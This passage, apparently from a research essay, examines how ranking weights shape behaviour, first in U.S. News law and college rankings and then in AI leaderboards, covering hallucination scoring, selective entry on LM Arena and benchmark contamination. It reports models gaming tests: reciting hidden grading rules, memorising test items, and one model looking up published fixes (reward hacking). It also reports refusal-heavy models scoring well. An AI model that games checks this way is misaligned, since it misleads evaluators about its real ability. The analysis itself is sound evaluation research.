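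Derek Muller, now a law professor at Notre Dame, had measured how hard each school was chasing its medians, in Excess of Democracy's *Which law schools are most aggressively pursuing admissions UGPA and LSAT medians?* (2023). He took the scores at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each entering class and calculated

(75th − 50th) − (50th − 25th)

A strongly negative result means the upper half of the class bunches just above the median while the lower half trails well below it. The three LSAT scores were 169, 168 and 156 at the University of Georgia, which gives 1 − 12 = −11 points, and 176, 173 and 170 at Stanford, which gives 0. Muller's own rankings used each score's position among all test-takers because a point means more in some parts of the scale than in others. A school might also get a strongly negative result by admitting people with low scores and excellent grades, but that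 mixture helps it raise both medians too. Muller expected schools to gain much less from chasing medians under the new weights and wondered whether the practice would fade.

The class that entered in autumn 2025 provides some evidence that schools had begun to worry about the students most likely to fail the bar. According to TaxProf Blog's *Muller* (2026), scores and grades at the 25th percentile, which don't count in the ranking, rose faster on the whole than the medians, which do. The comparison is useful because both figures describe the same class at the same school, so a general improvement in applicants should affect both.

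Applicants surged that year, but the surge may not have affected medians and lower scores equally, since a school whose median is already close to the top of the scale has more room to improve lower down. LSAT scores are also an imperfect measure because they have been rising generally, even though the test's makers design it so that a score means the same in any year. *Muller* (2025), on TaxProf Blog, showed this rise and found no common strategy across schools. Some enlarged their classes, some raised their medians and others strengthened the bottom of the class.

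Medians were still rising in 2025, when the average school's median LSAT score went up by 1.79 points and only three schools' medians fell, according to the admissions consultancy Spivey Consulting's *What We Learned from Law Schools' 2025 ABA 509 Disclosures* (2025). Two of the schools that Muller had listed in 2023 for their lopsided grades now led the country. Washington University in St. Louis had the highest median LSAT score, 175, up from 172, and Texas A&M had the highest median grades. With so many strong applicants, a school could raise its median without much effort, so these figures don't prove that either school was still chasing higher medians. But they make it difficult to believe that every law school lost interest in medians once their weight fell by more than half.

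Scholarships didn't disappear either. In 2017–18, 73.4% of law students received a tuition discount, according to *The Law School Students Who Help Pay Their Peers' Tuition* (Zaretsky, 2019). By autumn 2025, Spivey Consulting reports, 79% received grants, and more than a third had at least half their tuition covered. Muller found that awards rose that year only about as fast as prices, at a time when strong demand would have let schools cut awards. But discounting had already been spreading for a long time. The share of law students paying full price fell from more than half around 2000 to about a quarter in 2017, according to LexBlog's *2017 Full-Time Law Students Paying Full Tuition Rises by 0.4 Percentage Points* (2019). A school that stopped offering discounts while its rivals continued would lose students under any formula.

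An article from LSAC, the organisation that runs the LSAT, still attributed the preference for merit scholarships largely to schools' wish for higher scores and grades. It said schools were starting to discuss need-based aid, but gave new limits on federal student loans as the reason.

The delay in bar results may explain some of this inertia. Admitting a high scorer improves a school's median the same autumn, but the benefit of rejecting someone likely to fail the bar appears after that class graduates, three years later for full-time students. In 2024 U.S. News also began averaging bar passage and employment over two years (*Muller* 2024, TaxProf Blog), so a good year now takes longer to have its full effect. The first full-time students whom schools chose after seeing the new weights graduated only in 2026 or will graduate in 2027.

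Employment has almost twice its old weight, but the effect of this change is again hard to isolate because the class of 2024 found jobs at a record rate, which Spivey Consulting attributes to a strong legal market. Law schools can also fund jobs for their own graduates, and U.S. News agreed to give full credit for some long-term fellowships funded this way, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. A better employment figure might therefore reflect demand for lawyers, better career advice or the school's own spending.

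Law school ranks changed immediately under the new formula, but that is little evidence of how the schools behaved. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same 14 schools had filled the top 14 places for decades before 2023, with three tiny exceptions. Under the new formula, they no longer do. Frye and Ryan argue in the *Indiana Law Journal* that U.S. News made its ranking more volatile to keep law schools interested in it.

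Muller's comparison does not estimate how much of the change the formula caused. Henderson and Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, used regression to explain changes in schools' medians from 1993 to 2004, before either change of method. A school's starting position strongly predicted whether it would gain or lose, and many students seemed to care more about studying near the law firms they hoped to join than about rank. A study of the 2023 formula would have to separate the formula's effect from earlier trends like these. Medical schools might serve as a comparison group, because U.S. News cut the weight of their entrance test only from 13% to 10% that year, as Higher Ed Dive reported.

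### Class size and alumni giving

In September 2023 U.S. News made what it called the most significant change in the history of its college ranking, according to Georgetown University. It removed four components with a combined weight of 16%. Class size accounted for half of that weight, so it is a better test of the theory than the acceptance rate was.

Small classes are expensive, and U.S. News no longer rewards them in its ranking. If the weight on class size was keeping classes small, colleges short of money should now let them grow. Average class size would be a misleading measure of this effect, because the pandemic disrupted teaching and enrolment, and a college that loses students will have smaller classes even if its policy stays the same.

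A more precise test would look at classes just below the old formula's limit of 20 students. Colleges have no educational reason to prefer 19 students to 20, so if a college capped many classes at 19 and dropped the cap after 2023, the formula would be the most likely cause. Classes of 12 or 30 at the same college would be the comparison group, since a pandemic or budget cut should not affect classes of 19 differently. U.S. News still shows class sizes in its college profiles, according to Inside Higher Ed, but the test needs exact enrolments, which colleges hold.

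Alumni giving allows a similar test. The formula counted the share of graduates who gave, so a $5 gift from a new donor raised the score, while another $1 million from an existing donor didn't. A college that had been soliciting small gifts for the ranking could now stop and concentrate on rich donors. If colleges did this, the number of donors would fall much faster than the total given. Fundraisers may have been moving towards large gifts anyway, so the timing of the decline would matter. U.S. News had already cut the component from 5% to 3% in the 2021 edition, which should have produced a smaller shift of the same kind.

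Even without these tests, it is fairly certain that a college that misreports its class sizes no longer gains places under the new formula. Kelchen noted that U.S. News now takes most of its data from sources other than the colleges.

### Weight and prestige

Weight and prestige are compatible explanations, since a law school presumably wants a high rank because a high rank is prestigious. Prestige can explain why George Washington wanted to return to 20th place, but we need the change in which students the ranking counted to explain why the school chose to admit fewer evening students, and why it did so in 2009 and not in 2008.

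The main difficulty is that some components are prestigious in themselves. Applicants admire a low acceptance rate and a high median LSAT score, so schools have reason to pursue both even if the ranking gives them no weight. This may be why removing or cutting these weights had so little visible effect. It also means that a weight can help start a practice that continues after the weight is removed. Evening students' scores carried almost no prestige before 2009, and when the ranking began to count them, at least one school responded within one admission season.

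This evidence suggests that the formula affects decisions a school can make quickly and cheaply, such as whom to admit to an evening programme, but it rests heavily on one dean's account. The faster rise at the bottom of law school classes also suggests this, though the surge in applicants could have caused much of it. We cannot calculate from either case how much a school's behaviour changes for each point of weight, and neither case shows that putting more weight on graduation or bar passage leads a school to teach better.

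## Observed conduct of AI developers under published leaderboards

A law school dean at George Washington University told alumni which students the school had stopped admitting and which ranking rule had prompted the change. The long reports that AI developers publish on their new models mostly list scores and seldom explain what the developer was trying to improve, so most of the evidence that developers respond to a leaderboard comes from how their models behave.

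### Quoting a score and training for it

Developers use benchmark scores to advertise. When Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks from its index in January 2026, VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. The same article repeats OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals on 70.9% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own set of office tasks from 44 occupations. It also gives Anthropic's figure of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The index then included a version of GDPval but not SWE-bench Verified, so Anthropic was advertising a score that had no weight in the index.

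With very little effort, a developer can run a finished model on dozens of tests and publish the flattering results. Training for a test takes staff and computers, and it changes the model. The scores in a release post are therefore good evidence of which tests a developer thinks its customers notice, but weak evidence of which tests it trained for.

Two papers written partly by employees of AI developers come closer to describing optimisation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), several of whose authors work at the AI company Cohere, explains that a company usually finishes development with several candidate versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one it releases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, states that language models "are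 optimized to be good test-takers". But neither paper mentions a company moving effort from one component to another because a ranker had changed a weight.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues study hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

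Kalai and colleagues attribute some of a model's false answers to its first stage of training, independent of leaderboards. In that stage, the model learns from a huge collection of text, and birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Developers then train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this later training because most benchmarks reward guessing.

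Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its average score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining to answer earns 0, so guessing is better even if the chance of being right is only 1 in 365. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

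Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include BBH, MMLU-Pro, MATH and MuSR, which Hugging Face averaged in its leaderboard. They also include GPQA (a multiple-choice science test) and Humanity's Last Exam (the forerunner of HLE-Diamond), and both were in the Artificial Analysis index in early 2026.

Their remedy is to print a confidence target t in each question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

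p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Some school exams have used similar penalties to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt these penalties because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little effect while most other tests still reward guessing.

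The formula shows how a model can maximise its score, but not whether any developer trained a model to do so. Models might guess because later training failed to remove a habit they learned from text. Customers may also prefer a confident answer until they find out that it is wrong. One way to separate these explanations is to change the scoring and see whether models guess less, and Artificial Analysis has come close to doing that.

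### What the index pays for "I don't know"

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, gives credit for declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis takes two components from it. One is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is

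hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it can't answer correctly. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy and non-hallucination components entered the index in January 2026 with a weight of 6.25% each. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised accuracy to 8% and reduced non-hallucination to 4%. Since September, accuracy has counted for 10% and non-hallucination for 5%.

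At today's weight, a developer that cuts its model's hallucination rate from 60% to 20% gains

(60 − 20) × 0.05 = 2 index points

That is twice the gap between first and second place when version 5 of the index came out. The same cut was worth 2.5 points in January and 1.6 in June.

A model that declines to answer also misses some questions it would have guessed correctly. For example, a model that can reliably answer 50 of 100 questions, and would guess correctly on one in ten of the others, gets five fewer right if it declines to guess.

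| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Points for accuracy | Points for non-hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Declines what it doesn't know | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The honest model scores highest by a wide margin, but a model that refuses every question scores almost as well as one that knows half the answers and bluffs on the rest. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't know very much, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

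The two weights together also imply a confidence target like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals on 100 questions. If it answered one of the 40 instead, a correct answer would add about 0.08 index points and a wrong one would subtract 0.10, so it should answer only if it is at least 56% sure. With January's equal weights, the target for the same model was 77%. Artificial Analysis made doubtful guesses somewhat more attractive in June by counting accuracy twice as much as non-hallucination. Developers probably don't adjust their models this finely, and the target also depends on the model's other answers.

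Kalai and colleagues' prediction that a few hallucination tests won't be enough to discourage guessing looks doubtful for this index. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10% and gives no credit for declining to answer. If a model declined 300 of its 1,000 questions and would have guessed 10% of them correctly, it would lose 3 percentage points on the test, or 0.3 index points, much less than the 2 points it could gain on the non-hallucination component. Lucky guesses are more common on multiple-choice tests, but the only one in the index, GPQA, had a weight of 6% in June and was removed in September.

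The prediction is more convincing for release posts, where developers quote tests one by one. A cautious model scores slightly lower on nearly every test, and there is no weighted total to offset the loss. A developer could also try to get the benefits of both caution and guessing by training a model to decline short factual questions but guess on anything that resembles an exam. This wouldn't be hard, because the standard instructions for HLE-Diamond ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, which makes the test easy to recognize.

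### Hallucination rates after January 2026

The clearest fall came a month after the component joined the index. On 11 February 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 56 percentage points below that of GLM-4.7, its predecessor. GLM-5 achieved this by declining more often. At the weight of 6.25% then in force, the fall was worth

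56 × 0.0625 = 3.5 index points

GLM-5 scored 50 on the index, against 42 for GLM-4.7, so over 40% of the improvement came from answering fewer questions wrongly.

GLM-5 also had a new architecture, about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7 and 24% more training text. Greater knowledge can't be the main reason it made fewer mistakes, because it seems to have answered fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which rose from −36 to −1. If GLM-4.7 had the highest possible hallucination rate, 100%, these figures imply that accuracy fell from 32% to 30%. If its rate was lower, accuracy fell by more. We would expect a small loss of correct answers and a large drop in wrong ones if Z.AI had trained the model to decline more questions.

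We can't tell from the timing why Z.AI did so. The company had only about five weeks to respond to the weight, which is enough time to adjust a model's willingness to answer but not to train a new model from scratch. Artificial Analysis (2025) had made the benchmark public in November, though, so Z.AI could have worked on it before it had any weight. Z.AI might also have wanted a more trustworthy model for its customers.

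Other developers moved in different directions.

| Developer | Model around January 2026 | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% (new question set) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 51% | GPT-5.5 | 86% |

The lowest rates fell too. In April, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 v2 (17%) and MiMo-V2.5-Pro (25%) among the lowest. By November, the leader was another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

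Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in October and warns against comparing scores across the two sets. The change should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because it mainly removed questions that had become too easy, and the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. The new questions alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the drop from 88% to 11%.

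OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the best evidence against a strong effect of the weight. In June it scored 55 on the index, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model then available. If GPT-5.5 had declined to answer as readily as Opus 4.8, its hallucination rate would have been 50 percentage points lower, which would have added 2 points to its index score at a weight of 4%. It would have led by about a point, provided it gave up few correct answers. OpenAI employees had explained in September 2025 why models guess, so the company knew about the problem. Either it didn't care enough about those 2 points or it couldn't gain them without making the model worse at something else.

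The fall in Google's hallucination rates fits the theory better, but Google had other reasons to reduce them. VentureBeat's article in January contrasted its models' high accuracy with their high hallucination rates, which was bad publicity whatever weight the ranking gave those rates. Businesses that use models for legal or medical work want fewer false statements, and Kalai and colleagues had just drawn attention to the subject. We also can't tell whether rates were already falling before the test began in November 2025.

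A hallucination test outside the index could help separate these explanations. Artificial Analysis runs one on legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives a document no credit if it contains a material false statement. A developer that wants reliable models should improve on both tests, whereas one that only wants index points has no reason to improve on the legal test. If scores on the two tests moved together, that would be evidence against the weight being the main cause, although a model trained to be cautious on one test might also be cautious on the other.

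Keeping the test questions private wouldn't stop developers from training models to say "I don't know." A model can learn to do this from any difficult questions, and the habit will carry over to ones it has never seen. This is mostly good, because users also want this habit, except when the model declines questions it could have answered.

### Benchmarks that left the index

If developers direct their effort according to the weights, progress on a benchmark should slow when its weight drops to zero. This can be tested on two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis removed from its index but still runs. It removed IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, in June 2026, and GDPval-AA, its own version of OpenAI's office tasks, in October.

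Nobody seems to have published a comparison of progress before and after either change. The raw scores exist, so someone could make one, but both cases have complications.

Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench because it was saturated, so the best models' progress on it would have slowed anyway. Small and cheap models would better test whether losing the weight had an effect, because many of them presumably still have room to improve and their developers lost the same incentive in June. If their IFBench scores stopped rising while they kept improving on other tests where they had as much room to improve, the lost weight would be a plausible cause.

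GDPval-AA had no such ceiling, and its weight fell from 20% in June to 10% in September and zero in October. AA-Briefcase is a natural comparison because it tests similar office work and has had a weight of 15% since September. If the lost weight matters, progress should slow more on GDPval-AA than on AA-Briefcase.

GDPval-AA's Elo ratings are a problematic unit of measurement because they depend on the other models in the comparison and on where the ranker fixes the scale. In June, Artificial Analysis set the level of human experts at 1000. In September, it fixed one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Ratings can move even without such a change. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 in June and 1760 in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published a month later. It would be better to count how often new models beat a fixed set of old ones, because that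 doesn't depend on the scale.

It is also too early to tell, because less than six weeks have passed since GDPval-AA left the index, and developers had largely finished training the models they have released since then. Even a clear result next year might be hard to interpret for OpenAI, which created the tasks and advertises its results on them. That gives it a reason to keep improving on them even though they no longer count toward the index.

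### Entering the best of many versions

The best-documented way developers respond to an AI leaderboard is to choose which model to enter. Singh and colleagues studied LM Arena, a vote-based leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena, using data on two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

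Testing many versions can raise the published score in two ways. One is luck, which inflates the winner's score as it does in any noisy ranking. If 27 identical copies of a model each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The versions may also really differ, in which case testing shows the company which one voters like most.

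Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the leaderboard, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated version in about 55% of direct comparisons.

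The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction, so even the larger gap could be partly luck. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, objected that the results for the identical copies were within the normal range of chance. That is true, but a company allowed to enter many copies and publish only the best one benefits from this chance variation.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both be right, because choosing from more versions should bring a larger gain. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the versions were assumed to differ. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests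 with 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

Arena's figure is plausible for identical copies. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is roughly 5 or 6 points, so the highest rating among 50 copies would be 11 to 14 points too high. But new votes remove only the part of a lead that is due to luck, so a company that has found a version voters really prefer will keep its advantage. Arena considers this desirable, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

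Whether optimizing a model for a leaderboard is desirable depends on what voters reward. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, and users were puzzled because it seemed worse than some models ranked below it. The leaderboard version, which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality", differed from the one it had released, according to the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. A pleasant conversational style is worth something to users, but it isn't what most of them would expect second place to mean.

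Companies can also train their models on the questions users ask on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same total amount of data but different shares of it from the arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result doesn't measure how much the model would have gained among human voters.

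Arena also denied that it favours large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Neither side is neutral, because several of Singh's colleagues work for a company that competes on the leaderboard and Arena has its reputation to protect. But neither side disputes that companies could test several unreleased versions without having every score published.

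LM Arena ranks models by votes and has no components with published weights, so Meta's 27 versions are evidence of selective entry but not that weights direct effort. They are also some evidence that developers care about their rank.

A developer could use the public benchmarks in a weighted index in the same way, by running them on each candidate before choosing one to release. Suppose two candidates score the same except that A is 4 percentage points better on Terminal-Bench-Science, weighted at 15%, and B is 5 points better on HLE-Diamond, weighted at 10%. A leads by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 index points. If Artificial Analysis swapped the two weights, B would lead by 0.35. A developer that released the higher scorer would therefore release a different model after the swap, even if the weights had no influence on how it trained either one. No developer is known to have chosen a model this way.

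### Who sets the target

In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means improving a model step by step against a chosen measure. Lambert adds that it is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the limits of what AI can do.

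If Lambert is right, a published index could influence even developers who have no wish to game it. A team that doesn't know what to improve next can adopt the index's tests as its list of goals. The choice of components might then matter more than their exact weights, because a team may work on every test without calculating what a point on each is worth. This would also fit the result of GPT-5.5, which scored very well on the index overall but missed 2 points that were easy to gain.

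Developers also influence what the indexes measure. OpenAI published GDPval in 2025 to measure economically useful work. Artificial Analysis then built GDPval-AA from it and by June 2026 had given it a weight of 20%, the largest in the index. In November Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind launched another office-work benchmark, which DeepMind had created. Models may therefore improve at the tasks an index rewards because the ranker chose tasks that developers were already working on.

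Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, to its index in September with 15% of the weight, but it had been publishing scores on the test since at least mid-July. An analyst could therefore check whether models improved faster on AA-Briefcase after it began to count toward the index than before.

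## Experiments on public test questions, and where the comparison with colleges fails

Researchers can copy a language model, train one copy on a benchmark's questions and compare the two scores, but they can't run the same college with and without a ranking. The experiments described here measure how many points a developer gains by working on one test, which is one of the two quantities in the theory. None of them varied a published weight, so they can't show that a weight directed a developer's effort.

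A model's score on a public benchmark can rise in three ways without the model becoming generally better. The model may memorise test questions that appear in its training data. The developer may train it on tasks that resemble those questions. Or the developer may try several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or settings, and publish the best result.

| Source of the extra points | How to detect it | Why the sign can mislead |
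|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | The model recites items that aren't in its prompt, or its score drops on reworded questions | The model may also be able to solve the items it remembers |
| Training on similar tasks | The gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks, or a lead disappears once all models get the same training | The training may have taught a useful skill |
| Choosing the best checkpoint or settings | The score drops when someone else runs the test under fixed settings, or on new questions | Scores also vary by chance |

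### A new test in an old style

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out whether models had learned arithmetic or only this test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

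The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

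Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test. Models with larger drops tended to assign it a higher probability, but the link was loose. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Another group of models had a few GSM8K problems in its public training data and showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected similar problems for training, or had chosen the checkpoint that did best on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the two test sets may differ in a property that nobody matched. The drop therefore shows that some scores were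 too high, but not why, or whether anyone intended it.

One finding does involve a leaderboard. Several little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their high GSM8K scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark. Luck would account for some of this drop, because models near the top of a noisy ranking tend to have scored above their true ability.

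### What memorised items add

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text plus zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. They then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, and no model solved more than 0.04% of the altered versions.

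The whole gain in this experiment came from memorization. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could hardly do any competition mathematics, so it had no other way to score. A much larger model might learn a method from the same problems.

Even one copy of the test in the training data made nearly all the models better at predicting the text of the solutions than unlimited training on clean text would have, according to the trend Schaeffer and colleagues fitted. So a check for memorised text can find contamination that has barely changed a model's score.

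*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for such traces in four public base models (models that have finished only the first stage of training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. After one programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four in order, including a misspelling in the original.

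Across all its runs, ERNIE recited 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recited 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Average with no credit for recited items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
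| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because it assumes that ERNIE couldn't have solved any of the items it had memorised. If ERNIE could have solved about 70% of them anyway, it would have recovered 11.5 of the 16.6 lost points and tied for first. That is quite possible, since the other three models scored about 80% on the same benchmarks. However, the correction misses any items that a model has memorised but doesn't reproduce word for word.

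The same researchers studied Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test with a weight of 10% in the Artificial Analysis index. It checks the model's work on each task against rules that the model doesn't see while it works. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges from the hidden rules. In ordinary attempts it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

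If knowing the rules turned all nine tasks from failures into passes, the model would gain 14 points on the test and 1.4 points on the index, which is more than the leader's margin in version 5. The real gain is probably smaller, because the model may have passed some of these tasks anyway or guessed a few of the rules. The usual range of a soprano, for example, is in many textbooks.

A model that reproduces a test's questions in order has almost certainly trained on a copy of the test, but this doesn't show whether anyone included the copy on purpose. Developers collect text from much of the web, where old benchmarks are easy to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data of Olmo 3. This was probably an accident, since the Olmo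 team publishes its training data and had tried to filter out such copies. The team has since corrected the error.

### Does memorisation change the order?

If every model has memorised a test equally well, all the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this with four benchmarks whose questions exist in an original and a reworded version. Their measure for each model is

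memorisation = (original score − reworded score) − (the same difference for a clean model)

They need the second difference because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. The measure averaged 18.7 points on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, and was about −1 on models trained only on the benchmark's practice questions.

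Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models by each version. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K when the wording changed, so the method can detect larger effects. The agreement could mean that the 47 models had memorised the questions to about the same extent, or that few had memorised much.

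ERNIE's case is consistent with this result. The 47 models date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, while ERNIE is newer, and Xiao and Cheng say that a single model that has memorised far more than its rivals would disturb a ranking. Their main comparison also can't detect training on similar tasks, because a model that has practised thousands of arithmetic problems does well on both wordings.

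*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results on 89 coding tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have been trained heavily for the original tasks. But the drops are hard to interpret without a clean model, one that certainly wasn't, because we can't tell how much harder the changes made the tasks.

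### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and for over a year developers quoted their scores on it in nearly every major release. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and urged other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

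One reason was faulty marking. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that was missing from the problem description. The flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve honestly, no model could honestly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

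The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given a problem's identification number, recited the problem and its fix. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked some, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

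OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems each model could reproduce, so we can't calculate how much contamination raised any score. OpenAI also had a competitive interest, because the top score of 80.9% matches the one Anthropic had advertised for Claude Opus 4.5, though OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too.

These examples don't reveal intent either. The repaired software is public, and a developer would want to train a coding model on it even if the benchmark didn't exist. Publicity and public answers were enough to spoil SWE-bench Verified, which had no weight in the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026.

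The tests also accepted some incorrect repairs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests, which rejected about a fifth of the repairs it examined. The top five agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Epoch AI, a research organisation, still lists the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it found less contaminated. But Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that one model had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts on that benchmark.

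### Giving every model the same training

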